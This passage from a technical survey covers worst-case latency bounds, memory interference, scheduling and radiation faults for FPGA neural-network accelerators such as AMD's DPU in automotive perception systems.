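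The DPU communicates with DRAM in transactions. In a read transaction, it sends an address and receives a burst of data words. The numbers of transactions and words changed by less than 0.1% between runs of the same network and did not depend on the image. Software did not intervene during inference. Inference times were correspondingly stable, varying by at most 0.03 ms for each of the six networks. The YOLOv3 object detector, for example, took between 7.99 and 8.02 ms.

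The profiler also recorded how long each kind of transfer lasted. In YOLOv3, reading instructions took up to 2.35 ms, reading data up to 8.01 ms and writing results up to 3.48 ms. These times add up to 13.84 ms, but the total was only 8.02 ms, so the DPU must carry out some of these transfers at the same time. Across the six networks, at least 97% of the instruction reads and result writes coincided with data reads. Restuccia and Biondi saw no clear overlap between instruction reads and result writes. Their model therefore assumes that these two run one after the other, in parallel with data reads.

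### From bus transfers to a bound

The DPU has separate ports for data and instructions. Each port can send new read requests before it receives responses to earlier ones. Requests that have not yet received a response are called outstanding transactions. The table lists the quantities in the bound and their values for YOLOv3, with delays in cycles of the DPU's 330 MHz clock.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for YOLOv3 |
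|---|---|---|
| $n_D,\ w_D$ | Transactions and words in data reads | 84,410 and 1,011,665 |
| $n_I,\ w_I$ | Transactions and words in instruction reads | 16,060 and 64,240 |
| $n_O,\ w_O$ | Transactions and words in writes | 25,457 and 540,416 |
| $k_D,\ k_I$ | Most outstanding reads for data and for instructions | 14 and 2 |
| $d_r$ | Longest DRAM delay per read transaction | 40 cycles |
| $d_w$ | Longest DRAM delay per write transaction | 30 cycles |
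| $E$ | Longest total time with computation but no bus activity | 0.23 ms |

Sending an address takes one cycle. A word takes one cycle to read and two to write, and every write transaction ends with a one-cycle confirmation. The time for all instruction reads is then at most

$$R_I = n_I(1 + d_r) + w_I + \min(k_D\, n_I,\ n_D)\, d_r$$

The first two terms are the time that the instruction reads would need if the DPU read nothing else. The last term covers delays from data reads. The memory controller answers the DPU's read requests in order, so up to 14 data reads can be ahead of each instruction read. The number of delaying reads also can't exceed $n_D$, the number of data reads in the whole inference, so the smaller of the two limits applies. Data reads have a bound of the same form, with the roles exchanged:

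$$R_D = n_D(1 + d_r) + w_D + \min(k_I\, n_D,\ n_I)\, d_r$$

Reads and writes use separate bus channels and meet only in the memory controller. AMD doesn't document the order in which the controller serves them, so Restuccia and Biondi include this interference in the measured delays $d_r$ and $d_w$. For writes, this gives

$$R_O = n_O(1 + d_w + 1) + 2\,w_O$$

The bound on the whole inference is the longer of the two parallel branches plus the time for pure computation:

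$$T = \max(R_D,\ R_I + R_O) + E$$

Restuccia and Biondi call $T$ a response-time bound. It covers the time from when the DPU starts until it raises its interrupt, including memory delays. It does not cover camera processing, image resizing or any wait for another network to finish.

### The bounds for YOLOv3 and the other networks

Restuccia and Biondi plot their bounds in charts without printing the values, so the figures here come from applying their formula to their published counts and delays. For YOLOv3, the three parts are:

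$$R_D = 84{,}410 \cdot 41 + 1{,}011{,}665 + 16{,}060 \cdot 40 = 5{,}114{,}875 \text{ cycles} \approx 15.5 \text{ ms}$$

$$R_I = 16{,}060 \cdot 41 + 64{,}240 + 84{,}410 \cdot 40 = 4{,}099{,}100 \text{ cycles} \approx 12.4 \text{ ms}$$

$$R_O = 25{,}457 \cdot 32 + 2 \cdot 540{,}416 = 1{,}895{,}456 \text{ cycles} \approx 5.7 \text{ ms}$$

Instruction reads and writes together take up to 18.2 ms, which is longer than the 15.5 ms for data reads. Adding 0.23 ms of computation gives a bound of about 18.4 ms, or 2.3 times the longest measurement. The same calculation for all six networks gives these results:

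| Network | Longest measured time | Bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection | 7.12 ms | 21.3 ms | 3.0 |
| Plate detection | 0.75 ms | 1.7 ms | 2.2 |
| Plate reading | 3.07 ms | 9.8 ms | 3.2 |
| Object detection (YOLOv3) | 8.02 ms | 18.4 ms | 2.3 |
| Object detection (SSD) | 8.41 ms | 14.2 ms | 1.7 |
| Pedestrian detection (SSD) | 9.12 ms | 12.7 ms | 1.4 |

With a 33.3 ms frame period, the YOLOv3 latency bound leaves about 15 ms per frame for everything outside the DPU, compared with 25 ms based on the measured time.

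### Why the bound is so much higher than the measurement

Most of the gap for YOLOv3 arises because the formula adds the full DRAM delay of 40 cycles to every read, even though the requests can overlap. The DPU can have 14 data reads outstanding, and DRAM can work on several requests at once if they go to different banks. Many requests also take less than 40 cycles. The measured data-read time of 8.01 ms equals about 2.64 million cycles. After subtracting one cycle for each word, about 19 cycles per transaction remain, less than half of the 40 in the formula.

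Interference between data reads and instruction reads adds even more. With 14 data reads ahead of each instruction read, up to 224,840 data reads could cause delays, but the whole inference contains only 84,410. The formula therefore counts a 40-cycle delay to the instruction reads for every data read. These delays account for 10.2 ms of the 12.4 ms bound on instruction reads, which took at most 2.35 ms in the measurements. They also make instruction reads and writes the longer branch in the calculation, although that branch was the shorter one on the board.

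Knowing the exact number of outstanding transactions does not improve the bounds for any of the six networks, because the total number of reads is the smaller limit in both formulas. The bounds would be the same if the ports allowed more outstanding reads.

Restuccia and Biondi attribute most of the pessimism to missing documentation of the memory controller and the interconnect in front of it. With that documentation, they could account for parallel accesses to different DRAM banks. *Bounding Memory Access Times in Multi Accelerator Architectures on FPGA SoCs* presents a related analysis for arbitrary arrangements of AXI buses.

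### Moving the instructions out of DRAM

Instruction and data reads stop interfering with each other if they use different memories. Zynq UltraScale+ chips have 256 KB of on-chip memory with its own path to the FPGA fabric, and AMD's inference software leaves it unused. But the software provides no way to place DPU instructions there. The format of the compiled network is undocumented, and the closed-source driver sets the addresses the DPU reads from.

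Restuccia and Biondi solved this with a small circuit called DICTAT, which they placed between the DPU's instruction port and the rest of the chip. It works in two stages:

1. During one trial inference, DICTAT records the instructions that the DPU fetches and writes them to a file. This has to happen only once per network, because the instructions are the same for every image.
2. Before normal operation, software copies the file into on-chip memory. Whenever the DPU then requests an instruction from DRAM, DICTAT changes the address so that the request goes to on-chip memory instead. The DPU's interrupt at the end of each inference resets DICTAT to the first instruction.

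DICTAT needs 374 lookup tables, compared with 108,134 for the DPU, and adds no delay to the bus. For YOLOv3, it cut the longest instruction-read time from 2.35 to 0.89 ms. Total inference time barely changed, from 8.02 to 7.99 ms, because the DPU already fetched instructions while reading data.

The effect on the bound is much larger, because both interference terms drop out. On-chip memory had the same measured delay of 40 cycles, so the new values for YOLOv3 are

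$$R_D = 84{,}410 \cdot 41 + 1{,}011{,}665 = 4{,}472{,}475 \text{ cycles} \approx 13.6 \text{ ms}$$

$$R_I = 16{,}060 \cdot 41 + 64{,}240 = 722{,}700 \text{ cycles} \approx 2.2 \text{ ms}$$

Writes still take up to 5.7 ms, so data reads are now clearly the longer branch. With 0.23 ms of computation, the bound falls by a quarter to about 13.8 ms, which is 1.7 times the longest measured time. A designer can therefore reserve 4.6 ms less for each frame, even though the detector runs hardly any faster.

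The lane detection network's 275 KB of instructions exceed the on-chip memory, so it could not use DICTAT. YOLOv3's 251 KB of instructions only just fit. Restuccia and Biondi note that AMD's newer Versal chips have 4 MB of on-chip memory.

### How far to trust the bound

The safety of the bound depends on the delays used in the formula, which Restuccia and Biondi measured on a lightly loaded system. The processors ran Linux and a single application that only started inferences. They state that they did not aim to characterise memory interference from the processors precisely. In a car, the same processors might also handle camera images, plan a path and write logs, which would add memory traffic, as would a second DPU core.

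Each additional cycle of read delay adds 0.3 ms to the YOLOv3 bound without DICTAT, and the bound would exceed the 33.3 ms frame period if the delay were 90 cycles instead of 40. The 12-fold slowdown on the same board affected programs on the processors, so it doesn't translate directly into a DRAM delay for the DPU, but it makes a doubling of the read delay under heavy load seem quite possible.

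The pure computation time is also only the longest value measured in a test. For YOLOv3, it was 0.23 ms in the first 1,000 runs and 0.59 ms in the 1,000 runs with DICTAT. Using the second value raises the DICTAT bound only slightly, from 13.8 to 14.1 ms, but the two values show that a maximum from 1,000 runs can more than double in the next 1,000.

The assumption that the DPU reads data in parallel with its other transfers matters less. If the formula added up all reads and writes, with no overlap and therefore no interference between the two kinds of reads, the YOLOv3 bound without DICTAT would rise from 18.4 to 21.7 ms. A cautious designer could drop the assumption and use the higher bound.

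Restuccia and Biondi report that all their bounds held in the tests, and the recalculated bounds on total inference time also hold. But two recalculated bounds on individual phases are slightly too low. For the pedestrian network with DICTAT, the formula bounds data reads at 8.97 ms, while the longest measured value was 9.10 ms. For the plate detector, it bounds writes at 0.127 ms, while the longest measured value was 0.14 ms. Perhaps the DPU sometimes keeps a transaction open while it computes, which the profiler would count as bus time. The pedestrian network's total bound with DICTAT is about 9.6 ms, half a millisecond above the longest measured inference, and it exceeds that measurement only because the formula adds the computation time at the end.

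Because the DPU is closed-source, nobody outside AMD can check whether some rare internal state leads to more transactions or a longer computation than in these tests. The bound is therefore guaranteed only if the transfer counts, memory delays and computation time never exceed the assumed values, and if the model describes the DPU correctly. A safety assessor might not accept such a bound for a closed-source component.

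Restuccia and Biondi propose to monitor the assumed values during operation. A circuit similar to their profiler would compare the values measured during each inference with those from the tests and raise an exception if one were too high. The profiler needs only 256 lookup tables, so this circuit would take up almost no chip area. It could often give early warning of a late result, but it could not prevent one. A read that takes 400 cycles instead of 40 delays the DPU by only about 1 µs, so an alarm at the first slow read would usually leave time to switch to a simpler controller. Such alarms might be frequent on a busy system, and the designer would then have to assume a longer delay, which would raise the bound.

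## Memory interference and scheduling when networks share a device

A car may run one network to find lanes, another to detect pedestrians and a third to read signs, on the same chip. Networks on separate accelerator cores compete for DRAM, while those that share a core have to queue. The latency bound for a single DPU covers neither case, because it assumes light memory traffic and a free accelerator.

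### How the bus divides its bandwidth

An accelerator accesses memory in bursts, each with one address and up to 256 data words. When several accelerators share a port to DRAM, an interconnect selects which burst goes next. The AXI standard leaves the selection rule to manufacturers. AMD's interconnects use round-robin arbitration, in which accelerators take turns sending one burst each.

Everyone gets the same number of bursts this way, but accelerators with longer bursts get more bandwidth. Restuccia, Pagani and colleagues (2019), in *Is your bus arbiter really fair?*, showed that competitors can cut a victim's bandwidth to almost any level. If the victim sends bursts of $b$ words and each of $n$ competitors sends bursts of $L$ words, the victim's share of a busy bus is

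$$\frac{b}{b + nL}$$

If eight accelerators take turns sending one burst each, and one sends 16-word bursts while the other seven send 256-word bursts, the first gets 0.9% of the bandwidth. An equal division would give it 12.5%. *Priority-Aware Deficit Round Robin for AXI4 Bandwidth Fairness in ASAP-7nm Process* (2026) also reports a share below 1% for an accelerator with seven such competitors on an FPGA SoC.

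Long bursts also delay short requests. In *AXI-REALM*, Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) tested this on Carfield, an open-source chip design for cars and spacecraft. A processor core copied data while an accelerator transferred bursts of 256 words from the same memory. Each of the core's accesses took 266 cycles instead of 11, and the core ran at 1% of its normal speed.

Writes can block the bus even when little data moves. Once an interconnect has forwarded a write address, AXI reserves the write channel for that sender until all the data have arrived, and the standard sets no time limit. An accelerator that requests a 256-word write and then pauses can delay all the others.

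### Interference in the memory itself

The FPGA fabric and the processors send requests to the same memory controller. *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) measured how sharing memory affects an open-source NVIDIA accelerator in a simulated chip. Inference took up to 2.5 times as long when four programs on the processor cores wrote continuously to DRAM, and up to 2.1 times as long even when the programs' data fit in the cache they shared with the accelerator.

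Accelerators slow down the processors too. On the ZCU102's chip, writes from three processor cores slowed a program on the fourth up to 12-fold. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* reports a slowdown of more than 60-fold when three circuits in the fabric also accessed memory. Some of the slowdown came from the shared cache. A program that filters the detector's boxes or calculates a braking command could slow down as much.

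The delay that programs cause each other in shared memory depends on which DRAM banks they access as well as how much data they move, so a limit on total bandwidth does not by itself limit the delay. Each bank can have only one row of data open at a time, so requests for different rows in the same bank have to wait for each other. *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time System* (2026) reports a test on a Raspberry Pi 5 in which three attacking programs ran alongside a fourth program. When all three wrote to a single bank, they slowed the fourth 88-fold while moving less than 440 MB/s. Reads spread over all banks moved the most data of the four access patterns tested and slowed it the least.

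### Hardware that regulates the traffic

A burst equaliser sits between an accelerator and the interconnect and splits long bursts into short ones of equal size, so that round-robin arbitration divides the bandwidth evenly. Restuccia and colleagues' equaliser delays each transaction by one clock cycle. According to the FRED framework's *Bus Manager* documentation, it takes up less than 0.5% of a Zynq UltraScale chip.

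On Carfield, splitting every burst into single words raised the processor core's speed from 1% to 68% of normal. This helped much less when the core and the accelerator accessed DRAM through a shared cache. With a large data set, the core's speed rose only from 4% to 23% of normal, because the accelerator kept evicting the core's data from the cache, which no change to the bus can prevent.

Designers sometimes want to give accelerators unequal shares of memory bandwidth. *A Bandwidth Reservation Mechanism for AXI-Based Hardware Accelerators on FPGAs* (2019) introduced the AXI budgeting unit, which gives each accelerator a budget for a fixed period. Once an accelerator has used up its budget, the unit blocks its further requests until the next period starts. If the budgets total no more than the memory can deliver, each accelerator can use its full budget regardless of what the others do.

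This makes transfer times easy to bound. Suppose that an accelerator has to move $N$ words, always has its next request ready, and has a budget of $Q$ words per period of $P$ cycles. The transfers then take at most

$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{N}{Q} \right\rceil + 1\right) P$$

cycles. The extra period covers a start just after an earlier job has used up the budget. For a million words with a budget of 300 words per 1,000 cycles, the bound is 3.335 million cycles, or 10.1 ms at 330 MHz. The formula contains nothing about the other accelerators, but it does assume that DRAM can deliver all the promised words even when requests collide in one bank.

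The length of the regulation period also matters. During a long period, an accelerator can use its whole budget at once and delay the other units. A short period interrupts transfers that would otherwise finish without a break. Benz and colleagues tested a core that transferred data every 200 cycles alongside an accelerator that did so every 1,600 cycles. The core reached over 93% of its normal speed with a regulation period of 200 cycles. It slowed down with shorter periods, and the accelerator slowed down with any period below 1,600 cycles, so no single period suited both.

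AXI-REALM combines a burst splitter and budgets with a write buffer, which forwards a write only after all of its data have arrived, so a slow sender cannot block the write channel. A separate unit on the memory side monitors how long devices take to respond. If a device takes too long, the unit completes the pending transactions itself, notifies the processor and can reset the device. The splitters, buffers and budget units occupy 1.4% of Carfield's area and delay each transaction by one cycle.

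*AXI HyperConnect* (Restuccia, Biondi and colleagues, 2020) builds similar functions into the interconnect. A hypervisor, the software layer that keeps several operating systems apart on one chip, can change the budgets at run time and disconnect an accelerator that misbehaves or whose region is undergoing partial reconfiguration. The interconnect can also cap the fabric's total traffic to protect programs on the processors. *Fine-Grained QoS Control via Tightly-Coupled Bandwidth Monitoring and Regulation* (Brilli, Valente and colleagues, 2023) couples bandwidth monitors closely to regulators on such chips.

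Carfield has budget units in front of both its processor cores and its accelerators. On a Zynq chip, a regulator in the fabric cannot limit the processors' traffic, because that traffic reaches the memory controller without passing through the fabric. If only the accelerators in a car are regulated, heavy memory traffic from a program on a processor can still delay inference.

### What the stock three-core DPU does

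AMD's tools can place several DPU cores on one chip. Aromolo and colleagues put three on a ZCU102 and examined how AMD's software shares them among networks. They used the B512 version, which performs an eighth as many operations per cycle as the B4096.

The software assigns networks to cores in the order the networks start. The first three networks get a core each, and the fourth goes to the first core, even if that core is already overloaded and the others are nearly idle. If separate programs load the networks, the order and therefore the assignment can change each time the car starts.

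Each core then serves requests first come, first served, and finishes every inference it starts. An urgent request may have to wait for one inference of every other network on its core. If $C_h$ is the worst-case execution time of network $h$, the worst-case response time is the same for all networks on the core:

$$R = \sum_{h \text{ on the core}} C_h$$

SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, needs up to 51.7 ms on one of these cores. If it shares the core with ResNet-18 (127.4 ms) and GoogLeNet (180.1 ms), its result may take about 359 ms. Even these execution times are hard to determine on the stock design, because they depend on the memory traffic of the other two cores.

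### A design with budgets, priorities and chunks

Aromolo and colleagues placed a budgeting unit based on AXI-REALM between the three DPU cores and memory, and gave each core a third of the bandwidth. They timed each network over 10,000 runs, with traffic generators in place of the other two cores. The generators had the same budgets, so they could not take more bandwidth than a DPU core could. The measured times include the time the software takes to start the DPU and collect the result.

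They also had to work around AMD's partly closed software. An internal counter determines which core receives the next network, so their program loads tiny placeholder networks until the counter points to the desired core, and deletes them later. To schedule requests by priority instead of first come, first served, the program passes only one request per core to AMD's software at a time and keeps the rest in its own queue, with the most urgent first.

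Priorities alone cannot interrupt an inference that is already running. Aromolo and colleagues therefore split networks into two to four chunks at layer boundaries and compiled each chunk as a separate network. Each chunk's output is the next chunk's input. After every chunk, the core switches to a more urgent network if one is waiting.

A standard analysis for this kind of scheduling gives the worst-case response time. A network $i$ may arrive just after a less urgent network on its core has started its longest chunk. This wait is the blocking term,

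$$B_i = \max_{j \in \text{lower}(i)} C_j^{\max}$$

where $C_j^{\max}$ is the longest chunk of network $j$. (The exact formula subtracts one time unit, because that chunk must have started slightly earlier.) More urgent networks can then delay network $i$ until its last chunk starts. Consider a stretch of time in which the core is continuously busy with this work. The last chunk of network $i$'s $k$-th inference starts no later than

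$$s_{i,k} = B_i + k\,C_i - C_i^{\text{last}} + \sum_{h \in \text{higher}(i)} \left( \left\lfloor \frac{s_{i,k}}{T_h} \right\rfloor + 1 \right) C_h$$

Here $C_i$ is the sum of the network's chunk times, $C_i^{\text{last}}$ is the time of its last chunk, and $T_h$ is the shortest time between two requests for network $h$. The start time appears on both sides, so a program inserts a low value, calculates a new one, and repeats this until the value stops changing. The response time follows as

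$$R_i = \max_k \left( s_{i,k} + C_i^{\text{last}} - (k-1)\,T_i \right)$$

Suppose that SqueezeNet has to process an image every 150 ms, that ResNet-18 has to process one every 400 ms on the same core, and that each must finish before its next image. SqueezeNet has priority. The periods are invented, but the chunk times come from the measurements:

| ResNet-18 runs in | Longest chunk | Bound for SqueezeNet | Bound for ResNet-18 |
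|---|---|---|---|
| one piece | 127.4 ms | 179.1 ms | 179.1 ms |
| two chunks | 76.6 ms | 128.3 ms | 182.7 ms |
| four chunks | 54.4 ms | 106.1 ms | 252.1 ms |

If ResNet-18 runs in one piece, SqueezeNet may miss its 150 ms deadline. Priorities make no difference in that case, and both bounds equal those of the stock software. Two chunks are enough to meet both deadlines, and they raise ResNet-18's bound by less than 4 ms. Four chunks help SqueezeNet a little more but cost ResNet-18 another 69 ms. Its last chunk now starts so late that a second SqueezeNet image can arrive first and overtake it:

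$$s = 148.7 - 28.1 + 2 \cdot 51.7 = 224.0 \text{ ms}, \qquad R = 224.0 + 28.1 = 252.1 \text{ ms}$$

### What splitting costs

Some networks don't split evenly. ResNet-50 takes up to 285.6 ms unsplit, and its four chunks take 18.8, 210.7, 70.6 and 5.5 ms, so a more urgent network can still wait 210.7 ms for it. A cut inside the longest chunk might help, but each chunk's time depends on how AMD's compiler optimises it, so a designer has to compile and profile each candidate cut to learn its benefit.

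Splitting a network into chunks also raises the bound on its own execution time. SqueezeNet's bound rises from 51.7 ms to 76.6 ms with two chunks and 101.4 ms with four, because the analysis adds up the slowest run of each chunk. The slowest complete inference in the tests took only 58.4 ms with two chunks and 60.4 ms with four, because the slowest runs of different chunks rarely occur in the same inference.

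Most of this increase probably comes from software delays, since the compiler typically adds only two DPU instructions per split. If Linux occasionally delays a program by several milliseconds, the profile of every chunk can contain such a delay, and the sum then includes one delay per chunk. The measurements fit this explanation, since MobileNet-V3's slowest inference took 76.6 ms in one piece but 72.0 ms in three chunks. Splitting can hardly have made it faster, so even maxima from 10,000 runs can evidently differ by several milliseconds by chance.

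Splitting added at most 0.19 MB of memory per network, which is not a problem. With twelve networks split into four chunks each, start-up took 4.3 seconds instead of 3.5.

The small cores may be the largest source of delay. They ran at 90 MHz and took 285.6 ms to run ResNet-50, which is far too slow for most driving functions. In *Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the same network in 10.36 ms on average, using a single B4096 core on a ZCU102. If one such core processed all the networks in turn, an urgent request would wait much less than 210.7 ms, even without splitting. Aromolo and colleagues chose B512 because it saves power and chip area. A designer with enough power and area for a large core should compare it with the small cores before splitting any network.

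### How many workloads meet their deadlines

Aromolo and colleagues generated random workloads of 4 to 12 networks for the three cores. The load of a workload is the sum of $C_i / T_i$ over its networks, so three fully occupied cores have a load of 3. They tested loads from 1 to 2.8, with 500 workloads for each combination of load and number of networks. They calculated which workloads would meet all deadlines and ran them on the board to look for late results.

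When the designer could choose the best of two, three or four chunks for each workload, the new design clearly outperformed the stock software at every number of networks. Two chunks usually gave the best results. But with only four networks, the stock software outperformed the new design with three or four chunks at some loads, because splitting raised the execution-time bounds. With six or more networks, the stock software performed worst.

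These results don't show how much splitting contributes, because the new design also introduces priorities and assigns networks to cores better, trying up to three methods and accepting the first that meets all deadlines. Aromolo and colleagues did not test unsplit networks with priorities and good assignment. Splitting was essential in the two-network example, but with many networks per core, priorities alone may achieve much of the gain. For SqueezeNet with ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, they would reduce the bound from 359 to about 232 ms, since at most one less urgent inference could delay it.

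The test conditions were also favourable. Only DPU cores used the fabric, and the inference software ran at the highest priority, isolated from other programs. A real car would add camera circuits to the fabric and other programs to the processors. The traffic generators simulated busy DPU cores, but not processors that write to a single DRAM bank.

### From the camera to the command

The response times above run from when software requests an inference to when it receives the result. They exclude the time spent correcting and resizing the image beforehand and filtering the boxes afterwards. Aromolo and colleagues plan to include these steps, using a model in which a program pauses while the DPU computes.

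A designer could bound the extra steps separately and add them up, but they also affect the queue for the DPU. If the time to prepare an image varies by up to $J_h$, two requests for network $h$ can arrive closer together than its period $T_h$. The number of more urgent inferences in the recurrence then becomes

$$\left\lfloor \frac{s_{i,k} + J_h}{T_h} \right\rfloor + 1$$

In the example with two chunks, ResNet-18's last chunk starts after at most 128.3 ms, before SqueezeNet's next request at 150 ms. If SqueezeNet's preparation time varies by 22 ms, that request may arrive early enough to run before ResNet-18's last chunk. ResNet-18's bound then rises from 182.7 to 234.4 ms, although its own software and the DPU have not changed.

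Variations of this size are realistic under Linux, which AMD's inference software needs. Chen and colleagues cite jitter of more than 300 ms in the perception and planning modules of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Reserving a processor core for inference reduces jitter, as it did on the FALCON board, but inference still shares the caches and DRAM with other programs.

In the architecture of Biondi and colleagues, a hypervisor runs Linux and the networks in one domain, and a small real-time operating system with the watchdog and the simple backup controller in another. Only the real-time domain can operate actuators such as the brakes, because Linux may respond late.

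The response-time bounds set the watchdog's time limit, so the watchdog will interrupt healthy inferences if the bounds are too low, and the simple controller will take over later than it could if they are too high. Biondi and colleagues also warn against switching back too readily, since frequent changes between controllers could make the vehicle unstable.

### Predicting a late result

A watchdog reacts only when the deadline has passed. Chen and colleagues try to recognise a late inference while there is still time for another one. Their main networks run on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin GPU, with a ZCU102 board as a "deadline guardian":

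1. The processor sends each image to both devices. The FPGA stores it but does not start.
2. When the GPU reaches a chosen layer, a small statistical model predicts the finishing time from the time elapsed so far. Some versions also use the processor's load, temperature and clock frequency.
3. If the prediction exceeds the deadline, the processor aborts the GPU's inference and signals the FPGA. The signal takes 0.58 ms on average.
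4. The FPGA processes the stored image from the beginning with a faster network.

An early prediction leaves more time for the guardian but is less reliable. For ResNet-50 with a 16 ms deadline, a prediction after 3.3 ms leaves enough time for an 8-bit version of the same network, which takes 11.7 ms and classifies 75.6% of images correctly. A prediction after 11.6 ms leaves only enough time for a small MobileNet, which takes 2.6 ms and classifies 67.8% correctly.

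Chen and colleagues set deadlines that the GPU alone would miss in 10 to 20% of cases. The guardian greatly reduced the share of late results:

| Network on the GPU | Late without guardian | Late with guardian |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image classification) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (object detection) | 15% | 1.7% |
| PointPillars (detection in laser scans) | 20% | 1.0% |

At 60 frames per second, a 0.5% late rate still means a late result about every three seconds. When all three networks ran at once, their guardians competed for the single FPGA, so the queueing problem moved there from the GPU. About 14% of ResNet-50's requests for help failed in the best configuration, and 1.4 to 1.7% of each network's results were late.

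For ResNet-50, the FPGA alone seems better. Over 10,000 images, its slowest and fastest inferences differed by only 0.419 ms, so it would have met the 16 ms deadline every time. Its accuracy of 75.6% matches the combined system's best result across the four deadlines tested. The GPU adds more for PointPillars, whose accuracy is 79.0% on the GPU and 69.1% on the FPGA. Chen and colleagues also argue that an FPGA lacks the resources to run several large networks at once.

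The GPU's jitter depended strongly on the setup. An 8-bit ResNet-50 running alone on the GPU had a mean latency of 5.14 ms and a standard deviation of 3.14 ms. In a later experiment on the same platform, ResNet-50 running alone had a standard deviation of 0.03 ms, and its slowest run took 5% longer than the mean.

When three networks shared the GPU in that experiment, the two smaller networks missed every deadline and the largest missed 52% of its deadlines. NVIDIA's options for prioritizing work and dividing up the GPU didn't solve the problem for all three. But each network's deadline was only 20% longer than the time it took when running alone. If all three images arrive together, running the networks one after another can't meet these deadlines in any order, so the experiment provides little evidence about GPU scheduling under a lighter load.

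### Does every late result count as a failure?

Chen and colleagues treat a late result as a system failure, far worse than a loss of accuracy. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues disagree, arguing in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that guaranteeing every deadline is becoming impractical on complex hardware, and that designs based on cautious worst-case times reserve capacity for events that almost never happen. They propose measuring how far late results push the vehicle off its intended path.

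To do this, the designer first states which patterns of late results may occur, using rules called weakly hard constraints. Such a rule may require at least $m$ of any $k$ consecutive results to be on time, or allow at most $m$ late results in a row. The designer also decides what happens after a missed deadline. The controller can repeat its last command or send a zero command, and the system can abort the late job or let it finish and skip the next one. On a DPU core that completes every chunk it starts, an abort could take effect only between chunks.

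If $x[t]$ is the vehicle's state at step $t$ and $x_{\text{nom}}[t]$ is its state without any misses, the deviation over $H$ steps is

$$\text{Dev} = \max_{0 \le t \le H} d\left(x[t],\, x_{\text{nom}}[t]\right)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The system is safe if the deviation stays below a chosen limit for every permitted pattern.

An invented example shows why the pattern of misses matters. A car is 1 m from the centre of its lane. Without steering, the offset grows by 10% per step. Each steering command subtracts 60% of the current offset, so the offset halves each step if all commands arrive on time. If a command is late, the car does not steer for one step.

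| Late commands | Largest deviation |
|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.075 m |
| First | 0.60 m |
| First and third | 0.60 m |
| First and second | 0.96 m |

A late command matters eight times more at the start, when the car is far from the centre, than three steps later. Two late commands with an on-time one between them are no worse than a single late command, but two in a row are much worse. With a safety limit of 0.7 m, this car could tolerate all of these patterns except two late commands in a row.

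Checking every pattern of hits and misses quickly becomes impossible, since 100 steps allow about $10^{30}$ patterns. Xu and colleagues calculate upper bounds instead. One of their methods tries all permitted patterns over a few steps, encloses the resulting states in a simple region, and continues from that region. The enclosure makes the bound pessimistic, but the bound is safe if the model describes the vehicle correctly.

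For a controller with well-understood dynamics, this is a better measure of danger than the number of late results, but it still requires proof that the assumed pattern will hold. The miss rates that Chen and colleagues report don't provide that proof, because a 0.5% miss rate could include five late results in a row. A busy memory or a long queue can easily delay several consecutive frames.

The model also has to include the objects the network is meant to detect. If the late frame is the first one that shows a pedestrian, repeating the last command means the car doesn't brake. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, each such frame adds 46 cm to the stopping distance. A car with 2 m to spare could tolerate four late frames in a row, which add 1.85 m, but a fifth would exceed the margin. The designer would therefore need a guarantee that five frames in a row are never late.

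## How faults change the behaviour of an FPGA accelerator

The latency bounds above assume that the circuit stays as designed, but a single particle can change it. Cosmic rays that hit the atmosphere produce neutrons, some of which reach the ground. If a neutron hits an atom inside a chip, the resulting charge can flip the bit in a nearby memory cell. This flip, called a single-event upset, does not damage the cell, which will correctly store the next value written to it.

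The consequences depend on the cell's location. The table shows how long an error would last in the road-watching detector if the system had no protection or repair.

| Location of the flipped bit | What ends the error | Inferences it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration memory, including the AXI interconnect's | Rewriting the configuration | All until then |
| Block memory, weights in a DPU | The next weights from DRAM | One |
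| Block memory, weights in a dataflow accelerator | Reloading the weights | All until then |
| Flip-flop holding data | The next clock cycle | One |
| Flip-flop holding control state | Often only a reset | All until then |
| DRAM, camera image | The next image | One |
| DRAM, weights or DPU instructions | Reloading them | All until then |
| Processor or operating system | One or more restarts | All until then |

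### Altered logic and wiring

Many configuration bits have no influence on a given design. In *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) built the largest DPU on a ZCU102. AMD's tool marked 41.45% of the chip's configuration bits, about 59 million, as essential, meaning that their corruption could affect the design.

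Even an essential bit, when flipped, may cause errors only some of the time. A six-input lookup table stores 64 bits, one for each input combination, so a single flipped bit gives a wrong output for only one combination. If all combinations were equally common, a lookup table with one flipped bit in a DPU adder running at 325 MHz would still give a wrong output about five million times a second. The effect on the detector depends on whether these errors change a high or a low bit of the sum.

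The effect of a fault also depends on the accelerator's design. In the largest DPU, a fault in the circuit for one of the 16 parallel output channels would disturb a sixteenth of the channels in every convolutional layer. In a dataflow accelerator, a similar fault would directly disturb only one layer.

Upsets can also change the wiring. *Improving Fault Tolerance for FPGA SoCs through Post-Radiation Design Analysis* (Wilson, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 123 configuration bits that contributed to failures of a small Linux computer in an FPGA. Most caused a failure on their own, but a few did so only in pairs. Wiring was controlled by 88 of the bits. Upsets in 48 of these disconnected a signal, and upsets in the other 40 joined two signals together. An upset in another bit inverted the clock for a group of logic cells. The design contained three copies of most circuits, so these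 are the faults that triplication failed to mask, and the mix in an unprotected accelerator may differ.

Antunes and Podobas describe a beam test of the DPU in which system failures came mostly from the circuits that move data and schedule instructions. Upsets in the arithmetic circuits mostly reduced accuracy, which a watchdog would not detect.

### Corrupted weights, activations and instructions

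Flipping one bit in an 8-bit integer weight changes it by between 1 and 128 quantisation steps. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, one flip can turn 0.5 into about $1.7 \cdot 10^{38}$. Quantisation rules out such extreme errors, but it also removes the many low-order bits in which a flip would hardly matter.

The DPU fetches its weights from DRAM again for each image, so an error in its on-chip copy soon disappears. A dataflow accelerator may use only the copy in on-chip block memory. An error there can persist, because correcting configuration memory doesn't normally restore the contents of block memory.

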